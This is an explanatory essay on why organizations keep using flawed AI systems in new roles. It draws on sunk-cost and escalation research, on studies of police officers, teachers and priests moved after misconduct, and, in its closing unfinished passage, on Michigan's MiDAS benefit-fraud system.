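# Why organizations redeploy flawed AI systems instead of retiring them

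## What redeployment is and why an organization might choose it

An organization redeploys an AI system when it learns of a serious flaw and keeps using the system in another role, for other users or under new limits. The organization may be a company, a hospital or a government agency. The system may be anything from a program that scores loan applications to a language model, the kind of system that writes a chatbot's replies. Flaws are found through tests, complaints, court cases or ordinary use, and the organization then has to decide what to do with the system. Psychologists and economists studied much the same choice long before AI, in cases where people had to decide whether to continue failing investments or half-built public works.

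### The possible responses

Suppose a retailer discovers that its customer service chatbot invents refund terms. *Retirement* means ending all use of the system, whether or not the retailer keeps its files. Employees would then answer customers' questions instead. *Rollback* replaces the faulty version with an earlier one that quoted the terms correctly. *Restriction* keeps the chatbot in use with fewer powers, users or connections. For instance, it might answer questions about opening hours but pass anything about money to a person. *Repair* changes the system itself to remove the fault, for instance through further training on the real refund policy. The retailer could also give the chatbot a *new role*, such as summarizing customers' emails for staff who will read the originals anyway.

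These options overlap. Restricting a system counts as redeployment if the owner knows it has a serious flaw, and owners often restrict a system while engineers try to fix it. Rolling back to an earlier version counts as redeployment only if that version has the flaw too.

It can also be hard to say when an AI system is no longer in use. A developer of language models first trains a *base model* on a very large body of text, at great expense. It can then make several finished models from the base model by cheaper further training, perhaps one for conversation and another for writing software. Retiring one finished model leaves the base model in place, and a flaw that arose in the base model's training can reappear in any other model made from it. Developers' own staff and systems also use their models, whether or not the public can, which is called *internal deployment*. A model that a company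 has withdrawn from sale, or never put on sale, may still be writing that company's code.

### A rule for the choice

An owner choosing between retirement and redeployment can compare what each will bring from today on. Let V be the net value of the system in its new role, after running costs, and let R be what the owner would have to pay to replace it. The system does harm with probability p, the harm has size L, and s is the share of that harm that falls on the owner, with the rest falling on other people. Retirement costs the owner R. Redeployment brings in V, less the harm the owner can expect to bear, which is p × s × L. The owner therefore does better by redeploying when V − p × s × L is greater than −R, or, rearranged:

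V + R > p × s × L

For society as a whole it makes no difference who suffers the harm, so s drops out:

V + R > p × L

In an invented example where the two answers differ, V = 20, R = 10, p = 0.1 and L = 500, in any unit of money, so V + R is 30 and the expected harm is 50. The owner bears two-fifths of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers, so s = 0.4. Its expected loss is then 20, and redeployment leaves it 10 better off. Other people can expect to lose 30, so society ends up 20 worse off, even though the owner has correctly added up the costs it bears.

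If the new role is safer, with a 0.04 chance of the same harm, the expected harm falls to 20, of which the owner bears 8. The owner then gains 22 from redeployment and society gains 10, while retirement would waste a useful system. The basic case for redeployment is that many flaws matter only for certain tasks. A chatbot that nobody should trust with refund terms may be adequate at sorting email.

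The rule is crude because it assigns all the benefits to the owner and assumes that the people deciding know p. Where patients or taxpayers share the benefits, an owner may retire a system that society would do better to keep. And if the people deciding have never seen the complaints, they may greatly underestimate p. Suppose the owner bears all the harm (s = 1), but its managers think p is 0.02 when it is really 0.1. They expect a loss of 10 and a gain of 30, so they redeploy a system whose true expected harm is 50. In a large organization, the engineers who know of a flaw and the executives who would answer for it are often different people. An *accountability gap* exists when no person or body both knows of a flaw and must answer for the harm it does.

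### Money already spent

Neither formula includes what the owner paid for the system. That money is spent whether the owner retires the system or redeploys it, so it cancels out of the comparison. Economists call it a *sunk cost*, meaning one that no present choice can recover.

Past spending can still matter indirectly, through what it leaves behind. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes how Thomas Edison ran his lamp factory at full capacity in the 1880s and sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than their full cost of production. This was a good decision because most of the cost was already sunk, so output rose by 25 percent while costs rose by only 2 percent. The same reasoning can support keeping a flawed AI system. Its owner has already paid for the expensive part, so a modest new role only has to cover future costs.

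It is a mistake to count the money already spent as a reason to continue. In 1981 Senator Sasser defended an unfinished canal project, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, by saying that stopping it would be "a serious waste of funds already invested." Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to exploit this mistake by getting plants under construction before opponents noticed, so that nobody would dare to stop them.

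Their best-known experiment asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90 percent complete, another firm starts selling a plane that is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the remaining 10 percent to finish the project. A separate group was asked whether to spend the company's last $1 million of research funds on starting the same project, against the same competitor, and only 10 of 60 said yes. The students who imagined having already invested also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher, at 41 out of 100, compared with 34 in the other group.

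Another scenario is closer to the position of an owner who has a disappointing system and is offered a better one. A printing company has just spent $200,000 when a bankrupt competitor offers it a superior press for $10,000. When the company had spent the $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students bought the competitor's press. When it had spent the money on a new press of its own, only 43 of 81 did. The improvement was 50 percent in both cases, but replacing something new looked wasteful.

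All of that money was imaginary, so Arkes and Blumer also ran a test with real money. At a university theater's ticket window, they randomly gave some buyers of a $15 season ticket a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The effect was real but wore off after about six months, and the evidence for it comes from 54 people.

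Why should spent money weigh on anyone? Arkes and Blumer draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Their example is a football fan who has paid $12 for a ticket and wakes to a blizzard. Write v(g) for the pleasure of the game and u(−c) for the pain of the storm, and suppose the two exactly balance, so that someone with a free ticket would not care either way. For the fan who paid, staying home means a plain loss, u(−12). Going means v(g) + u(−(c + 12)). Since losses hurt less when they pile up than when they come separately, the storm adds less pain for this fan than it would for the holder of a free ticket, and going wins:

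v(g) + u(−(c + 12)) > u(−12)

According to prospect theory, people find losses especially hard to accept when they are certain, and retiring a system makes the loss certain. Arkes and Blumer think the deeper motive is a wish not to appear wasteful. They asked 89 people which of two identical TV dinners they would eat if they had paid $5 for one and $3 for the other and had to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. If that is the motive, giving a system a new role should be especially tempting, because the owner can admit that it failed at its old job without having to call the money wasted.

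### Do people cling to their own decisions?

Sunk cost alone would affect anyone who looks at the accounts. A stronger claim is that people who chose a failing course of action are especially likely to keep putting more into it. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*. The idea comes from an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976 as *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

In Staw's experiment, business students each played an executive at a company with falling earnings and chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development. Some then saw figures showing that their division had recovered over the next five years, and others that it had declined further while the rejected division improved. Finally, they split another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that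 participants whose division had declined put 64.8 percent of the money, about $13 million, into their original choice, compared with 46.0 percent, about $9.2 million, for those whose division had recovered. The effect was weaker among people who were told that someone else had made the original choice.

Other researchers have had trouble replicating this result. Armstrong and colleagues adapted Staw's materials to advertising and then to product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. In five of the seven, students allocated slightly less money after bad news than after good news. Armstrong and colleagues also raise an objection to Staw's design that seems right. His participants never had enough information to know which division was the better investment, so the experiment could show that people decided differently after bad news but not that they decided wrongly.

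Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used a Polish translation of Staw's scenario, also with a final sample of 365 people. Participants gave more to whichever project was doing well, and it made no difference whether they had made the first choice themselves. Staw had the responsible participants write down reasons for their first choice. Białek and colleagues left that step out, which could have weakened the sense of ownership.

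The rest of the record is mixed. In the public atlas of replications kept by the research-methods group FORRT, the entry for Staw's experiment, FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one failure (the Polish one) and one mixed result. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had been responsible for the investment. Another entry in the atlas, FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, casts doubt on the obvious remedy by recording a failed attempt to reproduce the finding that accountability reduces escalation.

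The evidence for the sunk-cost effect is stronger than the evidence for the effect of personal responsibility. Taken together, the experiments published between 1976 and 2013 show a sunk-cost effect, although its size depends on whether people are deciding to use something they have paid for or to put more money into an unfinished project. Training seems to offer little protection. Arkes and Blumer gave one of their questions to economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester, and the students answered much as psychology students did.

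There is reason to doubt that question as evidence of a sunk cost effect, though. People imagined they had paid for both a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more, and 33 of 61 chose the more expensive one. When Arkes and Blumer changed the story so that both trips were free prizes, 44 of 86 still chose the more expensive one. They treat this as a sign that personal involvement may not matter. It could equally mean that people take a high price as a sign of quality, with no sunk cost involved.

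Hypothetical questions have a more serious problem. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) found the usual sunk-cost effect when the scenarios were imaginary. When decisions had real payoffs, the effect reversed, and participants who had made larger first investments were less likely to go on investing.

The evidence that matters most for organizations comes from real firms. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studied American companies that bought other companies with their own shares. In many such deals the contract fixes the number of shares, so a rise in the stock market between signing and completion makes the purchase more expensive for reasons unrelated to the acquired business. Buyers who ended up paying more in this way were slower to sell the business later. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these cost shocks cut the rate of later sales by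 8 to 9 percent. Market movements after completion, which did not change the purchase price, had no such effect. The link between higher costs and slower sales weakened by 30 to 50 percent once the chief executive who had made the deal left.

This is good evidence that sunk costs influence experienced managers handling large sums, and some evidence that the influence is strongest on whoever made the original decision. But the effect is modest, and it is not evidence that sunk cost alone would keep a plainly harmful system running for years.

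### When persistence is reasonable

Refusing to quit is sometimes reasonable. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may do well to keep waiting, and Arkes and Blumer accept that such cases are not pure examples of the sunk-cost effect. Armstrong and colleagues make a related point about research spending, where revenue arrives long after the costs and early losses are weak evidence of failure. Their own data provide weak support for this point. Bad news led to more spending in only two comparisons, and both used quarterly results, which give an investment less time to pay off than annual ones, though neither difference was statistically significant.

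The decision rule can include the value of waiting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a flawed system is not worth keeping as it stands, but engineers see a 30 percent chance of repairing it within six months, after which it would be worth 40. Keeping it in restricted use until then would lose 5, including any harm. The expected gain is 0.3 × 40 − 5 = 7, so waiting beats retirement. That gain belongs in V because it lies in the future. It exists only if the owner will retire the system should the repair fail, which is when escalation of commitment would set in. The result holds for society only if the 5 also includes harm to other people.

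Reputation is a harder case. A company that withdraws one product may lead customers to doubt the others, and a manager who admits to a failure may lose a promotion. Armstrong and colleagues observe that conduct which is irrational for a firm can be rational for a manager who wants to keep a bad decision off the record. Such a manager applies the rule with a private V instead of the organization's. Guenzel tested for this motive and found no sign that younger chief executives, who have more of a career to protect, drove the result. This is evidence against career worries as the main cause in acquisitions, but they could still matter lower down an organization, where one failed project can do more damage to a career.

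### What each explanation predicts

Redeployment that leaves society worse off has three explanations: the organization bears only part of the harm, it counts money already spent, or knowledge of the flaw does not reach the people who decide. Each affects the decision at a different point, so the change that would lead to a different choice depends on which explanation applies.

If sunk costs influence the decision, a manager who had no part in buying or building the system should abandon it sooner than someone who did, given the same facts. Guenzel's finding about departing chief executives fits this pattern. But a change of manager is weak evidence on its own. Earlier research had shown that companies tend to sell an acquired business after the executive who bought it leaves, and Guenzel points out that the successor may have different beliefs about the business, or the board may have wanted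 a new strategy.

If an organization chooses redeployment because it would bear only a small share of the harm, a change in liability should change its choice, even when the same people decide on the same facts. In the first invented example, the owner switches to retirement once s passes 0.6, the point at which p × s × L reaches 30. A court ruling, an insurer's terms, or a contract that makes the supplier pay could move s that far. New managers should make no difference, since the owner would still bear the same share of the harm.

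If the problem is lost information, shared records, such as test results kept with the system or incident reports sent to whoever approves the new role, should change the choice. But better records will not help if the owner has little at stake. With s = 0.4, the owner in the first example knows the true p and redeploys anyway. Liability will not help either if the managers are badly misinformed. When they believe that p is 0.02, raising s from 0.4 to 1 increases their expected loss from 4 to 10, still well below 30. The two problems probably tend to occur together, because an owner who bears little of the harm has little reason to look for the flaw. A reform aimed at one of them can therefore fail even when it is based on a correct explanation.

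Telling the explanations apart in a real case requires asking the same questions each time, whether the case concerns a police officer reassigned after misconduct or software such as Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud. What did the organization know about the flaw, and did the people who made the decision know about it too? Who were they, and had they built, bought or championed the system? Who bore the harm, and how much did the organization suffer financially, legally or in reputation? What was the new role, and did it lower the chance of harm or only move the harm to other people? Finally, what happened after the redeployment? A single outcome is weak evidence of how risky the decision was, because a redeployment with a 4 percent chance of harm will sometimes end badly and one with a 10 percent chance usually will not.

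## Police officers, teachers and priests moved to new posts after misconduct

Police departments, schools and churches have long had to choose between removing a person they know to be a problem and giving that person another post. In 2014 a Cleveland police officer, Tim Loehmann, shot and killed twelve-year-old Tamir Rice. Loehmann's previous department, in Independence, Ohio, had allowed him to resign after a "dangerous loss of composure" in firearms training, and Cleveland hired him without reading his personnel file. A regional drug task force in Texas hired Tom Coleman even though its background check had turned up discipline problems, an accusation that he had kidnapped his son, and "possible mental problems." In 1999 police in the small town of Tulia arrested about fifty people, most of them black, on Coleman's uncorroborated word. Courts convicted most of them, and the governor pardoned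 them in 2003 after Coleman had been discredited.

The law professors Grunwald and Rappaport begin *The Wandering Officer* (2020) with both stories and then ask how typical they are. A wandering officer is one who is fired by one police agency and later hired by another. Some police experts thought such officers were very common and others thought critics had picked out a few shocking cases, but nobody had counted them.

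### Fired officers in Florida

Florida keeps a record of every police job in the state, with a start date, an end date and a code for why the job ended. Grunwald and Rappaport used the records of about 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 agencies from 1988 to 2016. They sorted the codes into voluntary departures and firings, and counted resignations to avoid dismissal or during an investigation as firings. They then put each officer's jobs in order to see who had found police work after being fired. They excluded officers who went straight back to the agency that had fired them, because an arbitrator had probably ordered many of those returns.

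In an average year, about 1,100 wandering officers worked in Florida, almost 3 percent of the state's total, and nearly 800 of them had lost a job for misconduct. The true number is probably higher, because the data omit firings in other states and officers who negotiated departures that look voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Deactivates the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database* (2025) describes a Texas study that found other agencies had hired a quarter of dishonorably discharged officers. The Badger Project's *Nearly 200 Wisconsin officers back on the job after being fired* (2021) counted officers who had returned to work after being fired or forced out.

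Still, about 81 percent of fired officers in Florida never got another full-time police job in the state, though some may not have looked for one. Among officers who had just left a police job, 17 percent of those who were fired found another, compared with 39 percent of those with no firing on their record. Fired officers who found another job typically waited 350 days, compared with 17 days for those with no firing on their record.

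The table covers the period after the new agency hired the officers. It gives the share whom the agency fired and the average number of complaints to the state licensing board about "moral character" violations, such as excessive force or perjury.

| Record when hired | Later fired | Later fired for misconduct | Complaints per officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, never fired | 8.7% | 6.6% | 0.07 |
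| New recruit | 10.5% | 7.2% | 0.08 |
| Fired from an earlier job | 14.7% | 11.1% | 0.12 |
| Fired from the last job | 18.4% | 13.8% | 0.13 |

Officers fired from their last job were about twice as likely as experienced officers with clean records to lose the next one. They also received about twice as many complaints of violent or sexual misconduct. Yet more than four-fifths of them were not fired again during the study, so a chief who hired one of them would usually have seen nothing go wrong.

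Grunwald and Rappaport tested whether wandering officers draw more complaints simply because agencies watch them more closely. The state opened about a third of the complaints without waiting for the officer's employer, and wandering officers drew roughly twice as many of these as well. The pattern was similar in agencies with fewer than fifteen officers, which can seldom afford special monitoring. It was somewhat weaker but still present in the fourth to seventh years on the job, when any probation should have ended.

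Officers fired from their last job were 6.0 percentage points more likely than never-fired veterans to lose the new job within three years. The gap could arise because wandering officers end up in agencies that fire a lot of people, but adjusting for differences between agencies only reduced it to 5.6 points.

A police chief needs to know how a wandering officer, one who lost their last police job, compares with whoever else would have taken the job. Grunwald and Rappaport had no data on applicants, so they matched each wandering officer with others who started work within 50 miles and 90 days of that officer. Agencies later fired 18.6 percent of the wandering officers and 10.8 percent of their matches. When the match also had to come from an agency with similar spending per officer, the figures were 16.7 and 9.0 percent.

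This is strong evidence that the hires were riskier than the alternatives, though it compares them with people hired nearby at the same time, not with the actual runners-up. Firings and complaints capture only detected misconduct, and the codes give little detail about what an officer did. One New York officer killed a woman in a struggle over his gun, fled and got rid of the weapon, but the official reason for his dismissal was "failure to safeguard a weapon." Agencies also presumably chose the more promising of the fired officers, so the results may understate how risky the rest would have been.

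Age, education, past complaints and the strictness of the new agency's hiring and training rules did not reliably predict whether a rehired officer would be fired again. The most useful sign of lower risk was that the officer had held another job since being fired and left it voluntarily. Even those officers remained riskier than colleagues with clean records.

### Why another agency hires them

A police department that hires an officer fired by another department has spent nothing on that officer, so sunk cost cannot explain the decision. But the department can save money, because most Florida agencies pay for their recruits' time at the police academy, while a trained officer can start work at once. Tuition at one academy program was about $3,400 for state residents in 2019. In the decision rule, these savings are part of R, the cost of a replacement.

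That saving matters more to agencies short of money or applicants. On average, officers fired from their last job moved from agencies with 343 officers and budgets of $87,000 per officer to agencies with 194 officers and $78,000 per officer. Grunwald and Rappaport mention small Alaskan communities where every applicant for a police job had a criminal record. In Washington State, tribal police hire four times as many officers fired elsewhere as their share of the workforce would predict, according to InvestigateWest's *A 2021 law expanded Washington's power to decertify police officers*. But shortage can explain only part of the Florida hiring, because nearby agencies with similar budgets were finding safer candidates at the same time.

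Some police agencies hire officers without knowing their disciplinary history. ScienceBlog's *The officers most likely to cause problems already had a record* reports that union contracts often restrict access to disciplinary files and that former employers keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. In parts of Missouri, officers resign during an investigation and move to a new department often enough that the practice has a nickname, the "muni shuffle."

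Florida agencies are less likely to have hired fired officers out of ignorance, because state law requires them to check an applicant's previous police jobs and why they ended. Fired officers also moved about as far as officers who had never been fired, an average of 44 miles compared with 42, though they might have moved farther if they had been relying on nobody knowing them. Many of the agencies probably knew about the firing and underestimated what it meant. Few agencies hire enough wandering officers to notice a pattern, and some chiefs believe that a person who has lost one job will behave better in the next. The chief in Sweetwater, Florida, said, "Of course I'm going to give somebody a second chance."

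The agency also bears little of the harm if the chief is wrong. Local governments almost always pay the damages when someone sues an officer, and about half of the agencies in one study contributed nothing from their own budgets. A town is directly liable for a bad hire only if the misconduct was a "plainly obvious consequence" of it. After an officer whom four agencies had fired killed the former mayor of a small South Carolina town, a jury awarded the family almost $100 million, including $60 million in punitive damages against the town, but the parties later settled for $10 million. Such wins are rare, and harms that never reach a court, such as humiliation or a wrongful arrest, fall on residents. Officers who moved after a firing went, on average, to places with a slightly larger black share of the population (18.8 percent, up from 16.8), whereas the share fell for never-fired officers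 who changed jobs. There was no sign that fired officers moved toward places with more crime.

Private firms also hire people with records of misconduct, even though, unlike police departments, they can go bankrupt. Grunwald and Rappaport cite a study of American financial advisers by Egan and colleagues in which about half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and other firms hired 44 percent of these within a year. Advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Like police officers, they tended to move to smaller and less desirable employers. Egan and colleagues suspect that some firms specialize in customers who are less able to recognize bad advice.

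### Teachers who resigned quietly

These moves depend on the earlier employer as well as the hiring agency, because the earlier employer has to let the person go without warning the next one. This is easier to see in schools. Dismissing a teacher can mean hearings, lawyers and a child giving evidence, and the school may lose. A quiet resignation avoids this. The school agrees to say little about why the teacher left, and a confidentiality clause binds them both. The teacher keeps a clean record, and the school ends its own problem with little trouble. The risk passes to pupils at the next school, which has no part in the agreement.

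*Selected Cases of Public and Private Schools That Hired or Retained Individuals* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, covers fifteen people with histories of sexual misconduct whom schools had hired or kept as teachers, coaches, janitors or administrators. Eleven had previously targeted children, as Cavanagh (2010) reported, and six used the new job to abuse more children. In many of the cases, an earlier school had let the offender resign quietly because a firing would have been expensive, according to Newser's *Sex Offenders Able to Land Jobs at Schools*. Other schools overlooked information they had, including one where an applicant answered "yes" when asked about a conviction for "a dangerous crime against children."

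GAO chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so six out of fifteen is not an estimate of how often such teachers offend again, but the cases do show how the moves happened. For a later review, GAO surveyed education agencies in all fifty states. Education Week (2014) summarized the findings as a fractured system of background checks, with state and district reporting rules that sometimes conflicted. No federal department had taken the lead in collecting data.

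The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 bars school systems that take federal money from helping an employee get a new job if they know, or have probable cause to believe, that the employee committed sexual misconduct with a student or another minor. They may still forward routine personnel files. The act leaves the detailed rules to the states. *Study of State Policies to Prohibit Aiding and Abetting Sexual Misconduct* (Anderson, Spector and colleagues, 2022) reviewed those state policies for the Department of Education. The ban works best against active help, such as a warm reference for someone the school wants to be rid of, and it is harder to catch a school that merely says nothing.

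### Priests transferred within a diocese

A school district that hires a teacher from another district can in principle check the teacher's record, but a priest who moves between parishes in a Catholic diocese has no new employer to do this. The same bishop receives complaints about priests, holds their files and decides which parish each one serves. If he moves a priest after an accusation, he knows about it and the new parish does not.

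In 2018, a Pennsylvania grand jury that had read the internal files of six dioceses identified more than 300 priests accused of abuse and more than 1,000 child victims. It described practices that recurred across the dioceses. In their records, officials used mild words for assaults. They had church-run centers evaluate the priests and told parishioners that an absent priest was ill. If the community learned what a priest had done, they moved him to a place where nobody knew, and they did not call the police.

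An earlier national study by John Jay College, commissioned by the US bishops, found accusations against about 4 percent of the priests who served between 1950 and 2002. Dioceses supplied the data from their own files, so the study could not count unreported or unrecorded abuse. Neither investigation followed transferred priests and a comparison group, as the Florida study did for officers. Both show that bishops knowingly moved abusers and that some of these priests abused again, but neither gives a comparable rate of repeat abuse.

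For priests, fear of scandal probably mattered more than the cost of dismissal. A public removal would have revealed the misconduct to parishioners, donors and courts, while a transfer kept it inside the church. Many dioceses were also short of priests, who take years to train. Some bishops relied on clinicians who said treatment had worked, and those transfers were both concealment and failed attempts at repair. Escalation of commitment may also have played a part, since a bishop who removed a priest after one transfer would have had to admit that the transfer was a mistake. The evidence cannot separate this motive from fear of scandal because both would have led to the same decision.

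Some police forces have also reprimanded officers accused of lying, stealing or abusing their power by giving them new positions, according to PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion*. The Chicago officer Jason Van Dyke had drawn at least 25 complaints, none of which led to discipline before prosecutors charged him over a shooting. The research PBS reports suggests that misconduct can spread to an officer's colleagues, so moving an officer internally may cause harm that doesn't appear on that officer's own record.

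Employers sometimes move staff internally because rules make it hard to fire them. The Badger Project notes that union contracts in Wisconsin can protect officers' jobs even after misconduct. Arbitrators can also overturn a firing. In Florida, about 8 percent of firings ended with the officer back at the same agency. An employer that expects to lose in arbitration may prefer to give the officer a desk job, or to accept a resignation that lets the officer move to another employer. Stronger protection against dismissal can therefore increase moves both within and between employers.

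### Registers and bans

A shared register is the obvious remedy if people's misconduct records do not follow them to new jobs. Almost every US state licenses police officers and can revoke the license, which is called decertification. No agency in that state may then hire the officer. The National Decertification Index collects these decisions so that other states can see them.

The index includes only decisions that states make and report. Grunwald and Rappaport cite a report that Georgia decertified 562 officers in 2015 and sent none of their names to the index, but also a study in which Florida and Georgia supplied more than half of that year's entries. These claims are hard to reconcile, which suggests that the records are poor. States also set very different thresholds for revoking a license. Georgia decertified 316 officers in 2016, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, while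 North Carolina, a state of similar size, decertified ten.

*A Statutory Analysis of the Legal Landscape of Police Decertification* (Dwivedi, 2025) found that five states had no way to decertify an officer in 2020, and that by June 2025 only Rhode Island lacked one. But only 27 percent of states expressly penalize agencies that fail to report misconduct, and 46 percent allow a decertified officer to be certified again, usually on conditions. Enforcement has also lagged in Washington State, which widened its decertification powers in 2021 and then built up a backlog of more than 1,500 cases, according to InvestigateWest. In New York, Central Current's *Inside New York's struggle to ban bad police officers from law enforcement* found that some officers decertified between 2016 and 2021 were still working, because the older rules let them retrain and return.

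A register that includes firings would identify more officers, since most misconduct never leads to the loss of a license. None of the wandering officers in the Florida study appears to have lost a Florida license before taking the new job. Illinois passed a law in 2016 requiring agencies to report officers who left over misconduct. Two years later, agencies had submitted only 26 names, and ten of those officers had found other police work.

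The federal government briefly had a broader register for its own officers. It opened in December 2023 and held records of 4,790 incidents, including resignations during an investigation, involving 4,011 people. The Congressional Research Service reports that in the first eight months of 2024 agencies looked up 9,362 officers and found 25, about one in 375, whose records came from a different agency. That yield is low, but a search is a small burden compared with a bad hire. Nobody has shown what the agencies did with the 25 matches. The Justice Department shut the register down in 2025 after President Trump rescinded the order that had created it.

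Doctors have had a stronger system for decades. The National Practitioner Data Bank records malpractice payments, certain disciplinary actions and the loss of hospital privileges (permission to treat patients at a hospital). It also covers doctors who give up their privileges while under investigation, so they can't avoid a record by leaving before the investigation ends, as many police officers and teachers have done. But hospitals need not report restrictions that last thirty days or less, so an institution that wants to avoid a dispute can keep the penalty short. Malpractice claims also depend so much on chance that legal scholars have warned against using them to measure a doctor's quality, and a register of accusations can harm competent people while missing dangerous ones.

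A state can receive many reports of teacher misconduct from within its borders but few from other states. Texas received 15,656 reports of educator misconduct in fiscal year 2026, according to The Dallas Express' *Texas watchdog shows how much school misconduct enforcement has grown*. Superintendents sent 11,881, and 89 came through the national association of state licensing directors. The low number from the association may mean that few offenders move between states, or that other states share little information.

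Florida is the best evidence that records alone are not enough. It had a statewide database, mandatory background checks and one of the more active decertification programs, yet about 1,100 wandering officers worked there in an average year. A register helps an employer that wants to avoid a bad hire, but it does much less when the employer is short of staff and someone else will bear the harm.

Since 2015, Connecticut has gone further by barring its police agencies from hiring anyone whom another Connecticut agency dismissed for serious misconduct, or who resigned while under investigation for it. The ban applies even if the hiring agency does not care about the risk, but it also excludes officers who would have done well. Grunwald and Rappaport call it a plausible backstop but do not endorse it. Good evidence on results is lacking for both the ban and the milder measures. The Council on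 Criminal Justice found almost no research on whether decertification systems reduce misconduct.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The comparison with AI models is useful only for understanding why organizations pass a known problem along, and some of those reasons are much weaker for software. The Florida percentages don't indicate how often a flawed AI model will misbehave in its next role.

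Dismissal shows most clearly how a model differs from a person in one of these jobs. A model has no union or right to a hearing, and no arbitrator can order its owner to take it back. The owner also doesn't have to promise silence to get it to leave. Customers may object to losing a model they rely on, and their contracts may give them some power, but that dispute is about service, not the model's rights. A police chief may feel that fairness requires giving an officer a second chance, whereas an owner can decide whether to redeploy a model based on its expected benefits and harms.

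The effects of retraining an AI model are also easier to check. A bishop had to rely on a clinician's opinion that a priest had changed, and no one could safely test it. A developer can run a retrained model through the same situation thousands of times and compare the results with those from before retraining, all before giving it a new role. But the tests cover only situations the testers thought of, so a model may pass them and still fail in a situation nobody simulated.

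A fired officer fills one post at a time, but an owner can put copies of a model into thousands of roles at once, and every copy will have the original's flaws. One bad decision to redeploy a model can therefore do far more damage. The copies also produce evidence faster. A small police department may hire one wandering officer in a decade and learn nothing about the average risk, while a company running many copies could measure their failure rate within days if it checks for failures.

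Copying also affects the shortage of replacements, because another copy of an existing model costs very little compared with training a new one. The flawed model may therefore be the cheapest option for every new task. A poor police department may be tempted to hire an officer with a record of misconduct because doing so saves the academy fees for one recruit. An organization that reuses a flawed model can make a similar saving for each additional role.

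Developers can publish a model's test results at almost no cost in a *system card*, a report on its tests, risks and safeguards that anyone considering the model for a new role can read. The report can still go unread, as Loehmann's file did. The developer also decides what to include, as a school does when it writes a reference, and may have similar reasons to leave things out.

Two mechanisms from these cases apply to AI almost unchanged. Withdrawing a model in public can damage its owner's reputation, just as removing a priest could damage a diocese's, and a quiet change of role avoids that. The new role may also harm people who had no say in it, whatever the tests showed. Moving a model from public sale to internal deployment is more like a diocese reassigning a priest than a police officer finding work at another department, because the same organization knows about the flaw, chooses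 the new role and controls what others learn. A register for outside employers would not help, because there is no outside employer. An effective check would have to come from someone with access to the records and the power to refuse the new role.

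## Michigan's benefit-fraud system and studies of abandoned algorithms

In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish benefit fraud. The agency held the records of what MiDAS did and also decided how to use it. In August 2015 it stopped MiDAS from deciding fraud cases alone but kept using the system, with staff making the decisions. It did not finish replacing MiDAS until November 2026.

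### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

MiDAS followed if-then rules rather than learning from data. The agency supplied the rules, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, programmed them. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. Under Michigan law, a person commits fraud if they are overpaid because they intentionally misstated or omitted something important, but MiDAS had no way to judge intent.

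MiDAS compared the weeks in which people received benefits with the wages their employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to break these wages down by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the total equally among the quarter's thirteen weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight would be shown as earning $500 in every week, including the eight without work. Khadija Cole, one of the people who later sued, received a notice that she had earned $733.45 in each of thirteen weeks.

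MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers to the second question. Under the rules, choosing "I needed the money" counted as fraud, even if the person had answered no to the first question. So did failing to reply within ten days online or fourteen days by post. Many people had little chance of replying in time. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped checking their accounts. Its emails did not mention fraud, and it kept mailing letters to addresses that had returned earlier ones.

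A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty. The penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts under $500 and four times the overpayment for larger ones, so an overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000. Interest added 1 percent a month. If nobody appealed within 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for payment and could have the person's tax refund seized. The agency could then take part of their wages.

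The agency wanted faster and better fraud decisions. Its consultants, CSG Government Solutions, also wanted to change the attitude of staff who avoided finding fraud because it seemed "too punitive on the claimant." CSG advised that MiDAS should recommend a decision and an examiner should review it. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree, which would have made agreeing easier. The agency went further and let MiDAS issue decisions itself, usually at night.

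### Who knew about the errors

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded." The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan leaves it unclear whether he gave this advice to Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or to her predecessor. Moffett-Massey testified that she was not aware of any "issues" with MiDAS.

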